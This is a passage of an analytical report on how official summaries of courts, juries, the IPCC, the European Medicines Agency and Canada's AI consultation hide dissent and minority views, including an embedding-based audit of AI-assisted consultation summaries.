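Comparisons among the courts of appeals are more convincing. From 1990 to 2006, a 10% higher caseload per judge was associated with about 7% fewer dissents, after controlling for the number of judges and their ideological differences. The dissent rate in one large circuit (a regional appeals court) fell from 3.6% to 1.7% when Congress divided it in the early 1980s. The researchers had expected the smaller number of judges to explain the drop, because judges who sit together more often have more reason to stay on good terms, but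 their regression suggested that a rise in caseload was responsible. It seems more likely that busy judges had less time to write down their disagreements than that they agreed more often.

An example from the model shows that a low dissent rate can hide a lot of disagreement. The example assumes a circuit with five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic ones. A judge who sits with two appointees of the other party disagrees with them in 40% of cases, and dissents in a quarter of those disagreements. Readers would see a dissent in 7.9% of all cases, close to the rate in the real sample. If the judges published every disagreement, the figure would be about 32%. The inputs are invented, so the match does not establish that real judges withhold three quarters of their disagreements.

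The measurable rewards of dissenting were small. Majority opinions in the courts of appeals were about 1,380 words longer when a judge dissented, after adjusting for features of the case such as whether the court reversed the lower court. Of the 80 dissents in the sample, judges in the same circuit never cited 72, and judges in other circuits never cited 75. The Supreme Court was more likely to hear a case if an appeals judge had dissented (9.0% compared with 1.7%), but part of this difference may be because dissents and Supreme Court review are both more common in difficult cases.

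Citations don't measure every kind of influence a dissent can have. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a tire plant, had waited too long to sue over being paid less than her male colleagues. Ginsburg dissented, writing that "the ball is in Congress' court". The House of Representatives passed a corrective bill that July, but a veto threat stalled it. Congress enacted a similar law in January 2009, after which courts had little reason to cite the dissent.

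A judge can also influence a ruling by threatening to dissent. If she cares more about the case than her colleagues do, they may narrow the opinion or even give way to avoid the dissent. A ruling without a dissent may mean that everyone agreed, that someone disagreed but did not think dissenting was worth the effort, or that a judge who threatened to dissent won a concession. Readers usually cannot tell which from the published opinion.

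### Juries that must agree

American juries normally give no reasons for a verdict, so an outvoted juror cannot publish a dissent. A unanimity rule instead protects her by letting her block the verdict. In 1972 the Supreme Court let states drop this rule in criminal trials, in two cases about verdicts of 10 to 2 and 9 to 3. The justices disagreed about how jurors would behave without it. Justice Byron White expected a majority to outvote the others only after discussion had stopped persuading anyone. Justice William Douglas, who dissented, feared that jurors would replace serious argument with "polite and academic conversation" once they had enough votes.

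Hastie, Penrod and Pennington tested such predictions in their book *Inside the Jury* (1983). According to Saltzburg's *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985), they recruited 69 mock juries from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties. Every jury watched the same videotaped reenactment of a murder trial, in which the defendant said he had stabbed a man in self-defense. The researchers told a third of the juries that all 12 members had to agree, a third that 10 were enough and a third that 8 were enough. Each juror wrote down a preferred verdict before the discussion, so the researchers knew the minority's size even if its members later kept quiet.

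The U.S. Supreme Court later cited the book among studies reporting that unanimity may produce "more open-minded and more thorough deliberations". Random assignment makes the book good evidence of the rule's effect, but only for one trial. Jurors might behave differently in a case that depended on financial records or on a single eyewitness.

*Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) provides similar evidence from real trials. It analyzed videotapes of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could decide a case. These juries generally debated the issues at length, as White had predicted. But the jurors knew they did not have to persuade everyone, and some majorities became dismissive of people whose votes they didn't need. The study found no sign that the outvoted jurors were irrational or eccentric. Jurors on split juries, in both the majority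 and the minority, rated their deliberations as less thorough and their colleagues as less open-minded than jurors on unanimous juries did. All 50 juries worked under the same rule, though, so some of this difference may come from harder cases rather than the power to outvote people.

The main drawback of requiring unanimity is that some juries reach no verdict. Diamond and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 6.2% of criminal juries fail to agree, and that 58% of those end with at least three holdouts. Allowing verdicts of 10 to 2 would reduce the failures to about 3.6%, preventing fewer than three retrials in every 100 cases. This estimate assumes that jurors would argue and vote the same way under either rule, and the justices disagreed about that assumption in 1972.

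Requiring unanimity can also create false consensus. Jurors who want to go home have a reason to press the last holdout, and if she gives in, the verdict looks the same as one that every juror believed. Justice Lewis Powell warned in 1972 of "agreement by none and compromise by all". Epstein and colleagues point out that a holdout's power is also limited, because the majority can let the trial end without a verdict and expect a new jury to favor the same side.

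The unanimity rule does not help all minorities equally. *A Jury of One* reports that in mock trials, jurors who argue for acquittal persuade their colleagues more easily than jurors who argue for conviction. The rule also forces the majority to deal with a minority but leaves no record of the minority's views, so it is a poor model for a report whose readers need to know what the disagreement was.

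### How the 1972 dissent became law

The four dissenters of 1972 believed that the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in criminal cases, requires unanimous verdicts in both state and federal courts. Four other justices believed that it does not require unanimity at all. Powell agreed with the dissenters about the amendment but thought that it did not apply in full to the states, and his vote decided the result. A summary that gives only the 5 to 4 vote in favor of the states leaves out that five of the nine justices thought the amendment required unanimity.

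Louisiana and Oregon kept their rules for decades. Louisiana had adopted nonunanimous verdicts at an 1898 convention whose delegates wanted to weaken black jurors' influence without openly excluding them. The state's voters ended the practice in 2018, but only for crimes committed from 2019 on. The change did not apply to Evangelisto Ramos, who was serving life without parole after a Louisiana jury convicted him by 10 votes to 2.

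In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Ramos and adopted the dissenters' conclusion. Gorsuch relied on what a jury trial meant when the states ratified the amendment in 1791 and declined to weigh the costs and benefits of unanimity, so the experiments on juries did not decide the case.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh paid more attention to the outvoted jurors, writing in a separate opinion that nonunanimous juries can "silence the voices and negate the votes of black jurors", especially when a jury has only one or two. He compared the rule to letting lawyers remove up to two jurors without giving a reason. He also quoted Justice Thurgood Marshall's 1972 warning that to "fence out a dissenting juror fences out a voice from the community". Kavanaugh could use Marshall's argument 48 years later because the Court had printed it in full instead of recording only that four justices had dissented.

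The dissent did not help everyone the old rule had affected. In 2021 the Court held that prisoners whose appeals had already ended could not use the new ruling to challenge their convictions in federal court. Successes like this are also unusual. Epstein and colleagues examined 206 Supreme Court cases with a single dissent, and in 175 of them the Court never cited the dissent.

### What the official summary leaves out

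The strong protection for dissents does not extend to the summary that many people read. An official called the Reporter of Decisions writes this summary, the syllabus, which appears at the start of each opinion. In *How Not to Write a Syllabus*, Wagner (2013), a former Reporter, describes taking the principal opinion and "boiling it down" to its essence. The chambers of the justice who wrote the majority opinion approved the text before publication. Ginsburg believed that busy judges and lawyers often have time to read only the syllabus.

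The syllabus of *Ramos* explains the majority's reasoning in more than two pages and gives a short paragraph to Justice Clarence Thomas, who reached the same result for different reasons. It mentions Alito's dissent only in the list of who wrote and joined each opinion. Alito argued mainly that the Court should stand by its 1972 decision because the two states had relied on it. The syllabus includes the majority's answer to this argument without mentioning that three justices made it.

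Every syllabus (the summary published with a Supreme Court opinion) carries a notice that the syllabus is not part of the opinion. The Court adopted this practice after the government relied on an inaccurate syllabus in a case decided in 1906. The notice discourages lawyers from citing the summary as law, but it doesn't give readers the dissenters' arguments, which the summary omits.

When the justices announce decisions in the courtroom, they likewise summarize only the majority opinion. But a dissenter who thinks the ruling is seriously wrong may read out her own summary. Justices did this seven times in the term that ended in 2007, which was then a record. Ginsburg read two of the seven, after reading only six in her previous thirteen terms, and she thought people noticed partly because the practice was rare. Dissenters cannot add their own summary to the syllabus. An AI system that received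 only the syllabus of *Ramos* could report who had dissented, but it would need the full opinion to explain why.

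## Expert panels: consensus text and recorded disagreement

Governments also ask expert panels what is known about a question, and the experts rarely agree on all of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) negotiates a single text that its member governments can accept. The European Union's committee on human medicines votes, and outvoted members can attach their reasons for dissenting. Both bodies record disagreement fairly well in their long reports, but much of it is missing from the short summaries that most people read.

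### How the climate panel approves a summary

The IPCC's members are governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports by assessing published research. A report can run to more than a thousand pages and comes with a Summary for Policymakers. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the IPCC, describes this summary as the panel's most widely circulated product. Ministers use sentences from it in speeches, and negotiators rely on it.

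Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the co-chairs of a working group draft the summary while the lead authors write the chapters. Outside experts review a first draft of the chapters. Experts and governments then review a second draft together with the summary, and governments send another round of comments on the summary alone. Finally, government delegates meet to go through the summary line by line. The chapters are too long for this, so governments only "accept" them, which means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed on each sentence.

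The senior chapter authors advise the delegates on whether the summary matches the chapters. Once the summary is approved, these authors may also change the chapters where necessary to make them consistent with it, as long as they list the changes in writing. Someone who later checks the summary against the chapters may therefore be reading chapters that were edited to fit the summary.

In IPCC reports, disagreements among scientists mostly belong in the chapters. Lead authors should identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. The requirement of significant support lets authors leave out fringe views, which journalists who tried to balance their climate coverage often included. According to the IPCC (2024), review editors, who do not write the chapters they oversee, must ensure that an annex describes any significant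 scientific differences that remain. The panel also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so a persistent reader can find an objection that the authors rejected.

Governments can also object to the summary itself. If the delegates can't reach consensus, they must explain their differing views, and a government may ask to have its view recorded. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), by the panel's chair, gives two examples from the 2007 summary on reducing emissions. One sentence states that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, and its footnote reads "Austria could not agree with this statement." Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects and cited a page of the report, according to which costs rise significantly once they include the value of other uses of the land. Readers can look up Tuvalu's reason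 and judge it, but Austria's footnote gives no reason.

These footnotes are for governments, so a lead author who disagrees with the approved summary has to rely on what the chapters contain. Delegates also use explanatory footnotes to get out of arguments about wording, and Skea lists several under the heading "Beam me out of here". One defines a balanced diet as featuring plant-based foods and also animal products from sustainable, low-emission systems. A reader who saw only the definition would not know that anyone had argued about it.

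### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use fixed terms for uncertainty, which the panel defined in guidance in 2010. Some stand for probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%. American intelligence analysts use a different range for "likely", so a summarizer that combines the two kinds of report can't carry the word over unchanged.

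The other terms express confidence, from very low to very high. They combine two judgments: how good and plentiful the evidence is, and how well it agrees. "Medium confidence" can therefore describe only three studies that all found the same result, or thirty that support two competing explanations. A decision maker might pay for more research in the first case, but in the second she needs to know what the explanations are and who supports them. Authors can show the difference by rating evidence and agreement separately, as in "limited evidence, high agreement". If a summarizer shortens this to "medium confidence", readers can no longer tell whether the experts disagreed.

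The terms can also make a sentence almost unreadable. The panel's 2014 report describes pathways that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C, wording that Skea calls "over-enthusiastic."

### Sea level in the 2007 report

In its 2007 report on the physical science, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. The table of these figures carried a warning that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Ice sheets lose ice by melting and by flowing into the sea. Some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, and the available models could not reproduce this well. The IPCC therefore assumed that the ice would keep flowing at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003.

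The text of the summary said that if the extra ice flow grew in proportion to warming, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimeters. It added that larger values could not be excluded, and that the process was too poorly understood to give an upper bound.

Suppose a port has a sea wall that can cope with a rise of 80 centimeters. Under the headline range of 18 to 59 centimeters, the wall has at least 21 centimeters to spare. Adding the 20 centimeters from the text leaves about 1 centimeter, and nobody has ruled out a larger rise. An adviser who copied only the headline range into a briefing would have quoted the report accurately but left out what the port most needed to know. Anyone who compared that range with the 9 to 88 centimeters in the panel's 2001 report might have concluded that the danger had shrunk, although the two ranges covered different uncertainties.

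The panel had no agreed figure for rapid ice flow, so its headline range covered only what it felt able to quantify. It had not outvoted a group of scientists with a rival estimate. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that this was a general problem, because emphasizing consensus draws attention to the expected outcome and a numerical estimate then anchors policymakers to it. Governments had by then accepted the basic science, so a full account of the uncertainty, including extreme possibilities that "consensus may exclude or downplay", was more useful to them than another demonstration of agreement. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist who also criticized the panel's caution about ice sheets, warned that "we may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters".

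*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply by other scientists, called several of the group's statements misleading and objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. The summary's wording gives the reply some support, since it included both the exclusion and a rough estimate of its size. But summary writers can expect readers to copy a range without the paragraph that qualifies it, because the range is easier to copy.

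The IPCC's later reports handled the problem better. According to Skeptical Science's *Vision Prize*, the sea-level estimates in the next report were about 60% higher than those of 2007. In 2021 the panel gave a likely range and then stated separately, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 under very high emissions. It also drew this possibility as a separate line on the summary's sea-level chart. A consensus text can therefore include an outcome that most of its authors consider improbable. Giving that outcome its own number helps, because readers can then copy it along with the likely range.

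### A tendency toward caution

Panels may lean toward caution even before governments see a draft. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, examined past predictions and found that scientists had underestimated at least some important effects of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientific norms such as restraint, objectivity and moderation contribute to it by making researchers reluctant to publish alarming estimates. If they are right, panels would still lean toward caution without line-by-line government approval.

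The evidence is only suggestive. Brysse and colleagues drew on particular cases, including Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and acknowledged that some predictions were too high. Oppenheimer was one of the paper's four authors, so it does not independently confirm his earlier argument. Other scientists reject the broader claim that their field got climate change wrong. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard replied that scientists had been making broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Both views can be correct if scientists predicted the overall warming well but were too cautious about poorly understood processes such as ice flow.

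### Why governments want a single text

A single text, unlike a collection of opinions, can keep disputes about the science out of later negotiations. According to *Governmental approval*, another book chapter on the IPCC, governments generally expect that nobody will question an approved statement in other international forums, especially the UN climate negotiations. A delegate who dislikes a finding therefore has to argue about it at the approval session. If each country could leave with its own version, negotiators might have to settle the science again before they could discuss emissions.

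Governments can approve a text without agreeing with all of it. Saudi Arabia accepted the panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming only with a written statement of "substantial disagreement" about its references to countries' climate pledges. The United States stated that its approval of the summary did not mean it endorsed all the findings. A reader who sees "195 governments approved this report" will probably assume more agreement than there was.

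The search for consensus also gives each government considerable power to delay, much as the unanimity rule does for a juror. Skea reported in May 2025 that the panel had failed in three sessions to agree on a schedule for its next set of reports. At the most recent session, it had not agreed on the record of the previous one.

Historians and social scientists disagree about how much politics affects the wording. John Houghton, a former leader of the panel's work on physical science, maintained that delegates had made no changes for political reasons. *Governmental approval* notes that social scientists have increasingly challenged such accounts. According to *Scientific consensus-seeking*, some philosophers object to consensus-seeking itself, arguing that it hides legitimate disagreement among experts.

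### Seventeen votes to fifteen on an Alzheimer's drug

Climate scientists who disagree about a quantity can often agree on a wider range, but a committee that has to recommend or reject a medicine can't do this. The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines must try to reach a scientific consensus. If it fails, Article 61 of Regulation 726/2004 requires its opinion to contain the majority's position and the "divergent positions, with the grounds on which they are based". Dissenting members therefore have a legal right to have their reasons included, whereas an American intelligence agency that disagrees with an estimate depends on the editors to print its reasons.

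The committee used this rule for lecanemab, an antibody that removes protein plaques from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. In July 2024 the committee recommended against approving the drug, which Eisai sells as Leqembi. The members thought the small benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Eisai asked them to reconsider and proposed excluding patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who face the highest risk.

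On November 14, 2024, the committee reversed its recommendation. The European Medicines Agency's *Minutes for the meeting on 11-14 November 2024* (2024) record 17 votes in favor out of 32, so one supporter changing sides would have produced a tie. The minutes also name the 16 people who signed the divergent position. That is one more than the 15 who voted against, apparently because Norway's representative, whose opinion the minutes list separately from the vote, also signed.

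The two sides used almost the same numbers. In the restricted group, patients on the drug got worse by 1.22 points in 18 months on a dementia scale that runs from 0 to 18, and those on a placebo by about 1.75. In the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2025), the majority acknowledged that the effects in the trial as a whole were small, but also described the result as about a third less decline, or a delay of roughly six months. It considered the risks acceptable if doctors selected and monitored patients carefully.

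The dissenters described the difference as about half a point, and doubted that patients would benefit noticeably. They gave several reasons:

- The evidence came from a single main trial, so the result should have been especially convincing.
- The agency's own advisory group of clinicians and patient representatives had not considered the effect clinically relevant.
- About 17% of treated patients in the restricted group had swelling or bleeding that was visible on scans. Most had no symptoms, but 0.8% had serious events and some patients died.
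- Scans and training could help doctors choose suitable patients, but some of those patients would still have fatal complications.
- The planned registry would follow only treated patients, which would make its results hard to interpret.

Further studies could settle some of this, such as the long-term effects of small bleeds, but not how much risk a few months' delay is worth.

The dissenters signed a statement of their own reasons, as they would in a court. It fills the last three pages of a 342-page document. The recommendation two pages earlier includes the words "by majority decision", and the committee's conclusion directs readers to the appendix, so someone who reads either passage has a good chance of finding the dissent.

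### What patients and the press could read

The European Medicines Agency's short documents on Leqembi contain no sign of the split. The two-page *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Leqembi* (2024) states that the committee "adopted a positive opinion". The announcement, *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease*, attributes the conclusion to the committee as a whole. The three-page public overview, *Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2025), states, "The Agency therefore decided that Leqembi's benefits are greater than its risks".

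The overview describes the risks, including serious bleeding. Patients can learn from it most of the facts that worried the dissenters, but not that nearly half of the voting members looked at those facts and would have refused the drug.

The European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2025), a longer question-and-answer document, may be more misleading because it does mention an objection. It explains why the committee refused the drug in July, how the company then restricted the drug's use, and why the committee changed its recommendation. A reader would reasonably conclude that the restriction had answered the objection. The dissenters thought it had not, because the benefit in the restricted group was about as small as before.

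The agency could have corrected this in one sentence: "Seventeen of 32 members voted for approval, while the others thought the benefit too small to justify the risk of fatal bleeding." A patient considering this drug has to weigh the same benefit and risk that divided the committee, and knowing that the experts were closely split might lead her to ask her doctor more questions. The reasons for leaving the sentence out are that a frightened patient may not know what to do with a vote count, and that the committee's approval has the same legal effect whether it passes by 17 votes or 32.

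The European Commission, which makes the final decision, could look beyond the short version. In early 2025 it asked the committee whether newer safety information changed the committee's opinion, and the committee said it did not. The dissenters had raised similar concerns, but nothing shows that their statement prompted the request. Patient groups also pressed for a decision, and Alzheimer Europe (2025) urged the Commission to use its power to authorize a medicine when the committee of member states delivers no opinion. The Commission approved the drug on April 15, 2025. In a statement quoted by Arab News, it said the agency had "concluded that the benefits of this medicine outweighed the risks" in a particular group of patients, which again presented the agency to the public as having one view.

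The EU is replacing the 2004 regulation. In *EU Pharma Package* (2026), the law firm Sidley expected formal adoption by the end of 2026 and a 24-month transition for many of the new provisions.

### The National Academies and the AI panels

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, combine elements of the two designs. Their committees aim for a consensus report, but a member who can't accept a conclusion may write a brief dissent for an appendix. Their 2002 report on fuel economy standards for cars also records a dissent in its summary. The summary states that "all but two members" believed that lighter, smaller cars had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional traffic deaths in 1993. A footnote names the two, directs readers to their appendix and explains that they considered the uncertainty much greater and thought the true effect might have been zero. It adds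 that they disagreed only about safety. Readers can learn the size of the minority, its estimate and the limits of its objection without opening the appendix.

Panels that assess AI face the same choice. More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but governments do not approve the text line by line, so the writers have less need to bargain over wording. The report mostly treats disagreement as part of its subject, describing, for example, how experts differ on whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Readers learn the competing positions, but not how many of the report's own contributors hold each one.

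The United Nations General Assembly created a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the Assembly asked them for an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

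## Canada's AI consultation: whose submissions the summary reflects

A government that consults the whole public may receive more text than its officials can read. In October 2025 Canada asked the public how the country should approach AI, and officials used language models to help turn the answers into a short report. The government also published the raw answers, so outsiders could check the report against them.

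### From 64,600 responses to six sentences

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) put 26 questions online for 30 days and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how the department used a survey-analysis tool and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the responses into themes. People reviewed the work at several stages and checked that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Outside experts suggested a way to refine "the search for meaningful minority opinions". The staff who wrote the report paraphrased the models' output or copied it directly.

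The 90% figure applies only to sorting the responses, not to the synthesis step, in which someone combines them into a text. Even if a pipeline sorted every objection correctly, the report could still omit them all.

The report covers each of eight topics in a short passage. The one on education and skills has six sentences and about 100 words. It begins "The respondents had a clear view" and reports that they wanted AI education in schools and universities, short credentials and a national literacy strategy. The last sentence lists concerns about lost jobs, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency". Nothing in the passage suggests that anyone opposed teaching with AI. The passage on safety and public trust, also six sentences long, represents critics better. It ends by reporting that "many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation.

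Readers can't tell how many people "many" refers to. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* tried to get a count by searching the responses for keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. This is a crude count, since someone who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or may think the existing law is good enough. But the two figures are close enough to cast doubt on "a clear view", at least for the consultation as a whole. A lawyer BetaKit interviewed was not surprised by the lack of detail, because such reports are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". ISED warns in its report that the conclusions do not provide a granular view.

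The department shortened the text again for a web page with almost the same title, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*. This version reduces the passage on trust to three bullet points about oversight, risks and enforcement, keeping the demand for regulation but dropping the sentence about skepticism toward generative AI. The final policy document, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, acknowledges "real concerns" about jobs, privacy and trust, then describes the government's plan as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted".

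### Disagreements among the experts

ISED used the same method on 32 reports by the 28 members of an expert task force. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist asked ChatGPT and Perplexity for the main themes and areas of disagreement in all 32 reports, then compared the results with the government's summary. The experts agreed that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it, but disagreed on how to regulate it. Some wanted to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The government's summary reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation but omits this dispute.

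Geist asked his models for disagreements, whereas ISED says it used its models to identify common themes. That difference in instructions could explain much of the difference in results, even if the models were equally good, and it would be easy to fix.

The government's editors may have done some of the softening. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, notes that people slant summaries without AI too, but that describing a technical process can make the result seem more objective than it is. She is also suspicious of the report's claim of a "general consensus" that trust depends on measures such as certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy programs. Respondents had also asked for strict regulation and penalties, and she calls the consensus "rather convenient" for a government that was probably already heading toward softer measures. Since the department did not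 publish its prompts or intermediate drafts, nobody outside it can tell whether a model or an editor removed a particular objection.

### How the audit scores a submission

Geist and Scassa relied on reading, while Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tried to measure the losses. The audit covers the two passages above on education and trust. After removing very short, French, duplicate and irrelevant answers, Mahajan had 2,496 submissions on education and 2,757 on trust. A submission here means everything one person wrote on the topic, which could include answers to three questions.

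The method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mahajan computed one for each submission and one for each of the six sentences in the official summary. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. A submission's coverage, meaning how closely the summary reflects it, is its similarity to the closest sentence:

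c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of submission i and sⱼ is the embedding of sentence j. If a submission's similarities to the six sentences are 0.30, 0.45, 0.62, 0.28, 0.41 and 0.36 (invented figures), its coverage is 0.62, and the other five sentences don't affect it.

Mahajan counted a submission as excluded if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the mean. For education, the mean was 0.51 and the cut-off was 0.39. By this definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of the people who wrote about education and 15.3% of those who wrote about trust.

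These two percentages are very little help in judging the summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the mean, so almost any summary, good or bad, would produce a similar figure. If ISED had written a much better passage on education that raised everyone's coverage by 0.10, the mean would have risen to 0.61 and the cut-off to 0.49, and the same people would still have counted as excluded. Mahajan also tried other cut-offs. At half a standard deviation below the mean, the rate for education was 31.8%, close to the 30.9% expected from a bell curve.

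### Which groups scored low

The cut-off is more useful for comparing groups, because its definition doesn't determine which groups will have the low scores. If low scores were unrelated to what people wrote about, about 16% of each group would fall below the cut-off.

Mahajan used a clustering algorithm to divide the submissions into nine groups for education and seven for trust. A language model then named each group after reading its ten most typical submissions. The table shows some results from the paper's first version, with head counts calculated from the percentages.

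| Group | Topic | Submissions | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% (170) |
| Criticism of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% (136) |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% (156) |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% (105) |
| Skepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% (2) |
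| Workforce skills for the digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% (0) |

Of the 421 people who scored below the cut-off, 397 were in three of the nine education groups. The group that distrusted technology and oversight made up 7% of those who wrote about trust, but 40% of those below the cut-off. The groups ranked in the same order at every cut-off Mahajan tried.

Mahajan concludes that the people excluded are those who dissent from or criticize AI. The table supports this only in part. Skeptics of AI in education were almost never below the cut-off. People who wrote about holistic education and community life often were, although their label suggests no particular hostility to AI.

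Submission length explains some of the pattern, but probably not much. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan estimated that being among the shortest fifth lowered coverage by about 0.04. Coverage for critics of educational technology averaged 0.325, which is 0.19 below the mean for everyone who wrote about education.

How individuals write does seem to matter, though. Of the 2,392 people who wrote on both topics, 154 were below the cut-off on both, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. But some of them may hold the same unusual opinion about both topics.

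### Subject and stance

An embedding usually captures what a text is about better than which side it takes. "Schools should teach children to use AI" and "Schools should not teach children to use AI" have the same subject and nearly all the same words, so their embeddings will be close together. A summary can therefore score well for people whose opinion it contradicts.

The skeptics' exclusion rate may be only 0.7% because their submissions and the summary both discussed AI in education. Their submissions could lie close to the sentence about integrating AI education across school curricula even if they argued against doing so. The low rate therefore does not establish that the passage conveyed their skepticism, and its six sentences mostly did not.

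The measure can also give a low score to a view that the summary includes. In Mahajan's example, someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement." The summary has reported the point in more general terms, but its similarity to the original will be only moderate. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

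The two worst-scoring groups were critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and oversight. According to Mahajan, the first group worried about data exploitation, corporate control of teaching tools and the loss of traditional teaching. The summary's passage on education mentions none of these concerns, so the group's low score points to a real omission. The second group's score is harder to interpret. The passage on trust reports strong skepticism, which covers part of their view. But it also says that respondents saw oversight bodies as essential, which does not reflect the view of people who doubt that oversight works.

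The choice of embedding model affects results for individuals more than for groups. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, and their results matched the first model's on whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases. By comparison, two models that each excluded 16% of people at random would agree in about 73% of cases. If two models each exclude 16% and agree in 86% of cases, more than two fifths of the people excluded under one would be included under the other. The same groups fared badly under all three models. An official could reasonably use the scores to decide which group's submissions to reread, but shouldn't use them to tell a particular citizen that the report didn't reflect her submission.

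Mahajan also had a language model compare each of the summary's six sentences on education with the ten submissions closest to it. The model classified four sentences as softer or more abstract than what people had written, one as faithful and one as a reversal. The last was the statement that respondents emphasized critical thinking "over narrow technical training". The closest submissions wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI, so this looks more like another case of softening. The model's answers were fairly consistent over five runs, but that doesn't show they were correct. On the topic of trust, its answers were too inconsistent for Mahajan to use.

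Another result in the first version is weaker than it sounds. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary also appeared in submissions, but only 13% of the key phrases in submissions appeared in the summary. Mahajan called this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any honest 100-word summary of 2,496 submissions will leave out most of what people wrote. The summary had 30 key phrases and the submissions had 2,272, so if each summary phrase had matched exactly one submission phrase, at most 1.3% of the phrases in submissions could have appeared in the summary.

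### The comparison that reversed

In April 2026 the first version of the paper reported that both official summaries did worse than chance. Mahajan drew six submissions at random, treated them as the six sentences of a summary, and recomputed everyone's coverage. Over 2,000 draws, the average coverage was 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust, compared with 0.514 and 0.533 for the official summaries, so six random submissions seemed to represent the public better than the government's text did.

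The revised abstract, posted by The Living Library, reports the opposite. The official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, but the difference was statistically significant only with some embedding models.

The result most likely reversed because the first comparison was unfair to the government. It set six sentences from the official summaries, which average 15 to 17 words each, against six whole submissions, which could answer three questions at any length. Members of the public wrote those submissions in the same form as the texts they were compared with. The six submissions would therefore tend to resemble the other submissions more closely than the official sentences would, whatever views they contained. Cutting the random text to the same length removes the advantage of extra words. The claim that the summaries were worse than a random draw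 should be dropped, and the fair conclusion is that they were somewhat better than random text or about as good.

After the revision, low coverage was still most common around criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight, while several other groups had few or no submissions below the threshold. The new abstract also describes the results more cautiously, as differences in "semantic coverage" instead of people being "effectively excluded" by the summaries.

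The revision adds a more demanding comparison, using summaries made of extracts from the submissions and kept within the length of the official ones. Mahajan built these summaries from some of the submissions and tested them on others, so that an extract could not score well just by matching the submission it came from. The extract summaries had higher average coverage than the official ones and also did better for the people with the lowest coverage. By this measure, ISED could have reflected the submissions more closely without giving the minister more to read.

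It is less certain how much better the extracts would serve a minister. If Mahajan selected them for high coverage, they had an advantage over a text whose writers didn't know about that measure, and testing on other submissions doesn't remove the advantage. The extracts may also be disjointed, and they don't show how many people agree with each one. But like a judge's dissent, they present objections in the objectors' own words.

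### People the audit could not count

Scassa reports that civil society groups and individuals signed an open letter against the consultation, partly because they thought the survey favored certain outcomes and a month was too short. The signatories announced a boycott and set up their own consultation. Even a perfect summary of what the 11,383 official participants said would have left out the signatories' views, and the government's report does not mention the controversy.

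The audit has a similar but smaller gap because it left out 71 French submissions on education and 83 on trust. It therefore can't show whether the summaries served French speakers as well as English speakers. The data also lacked the demographic details needed to check whether low coverage affected some social groups more than others.

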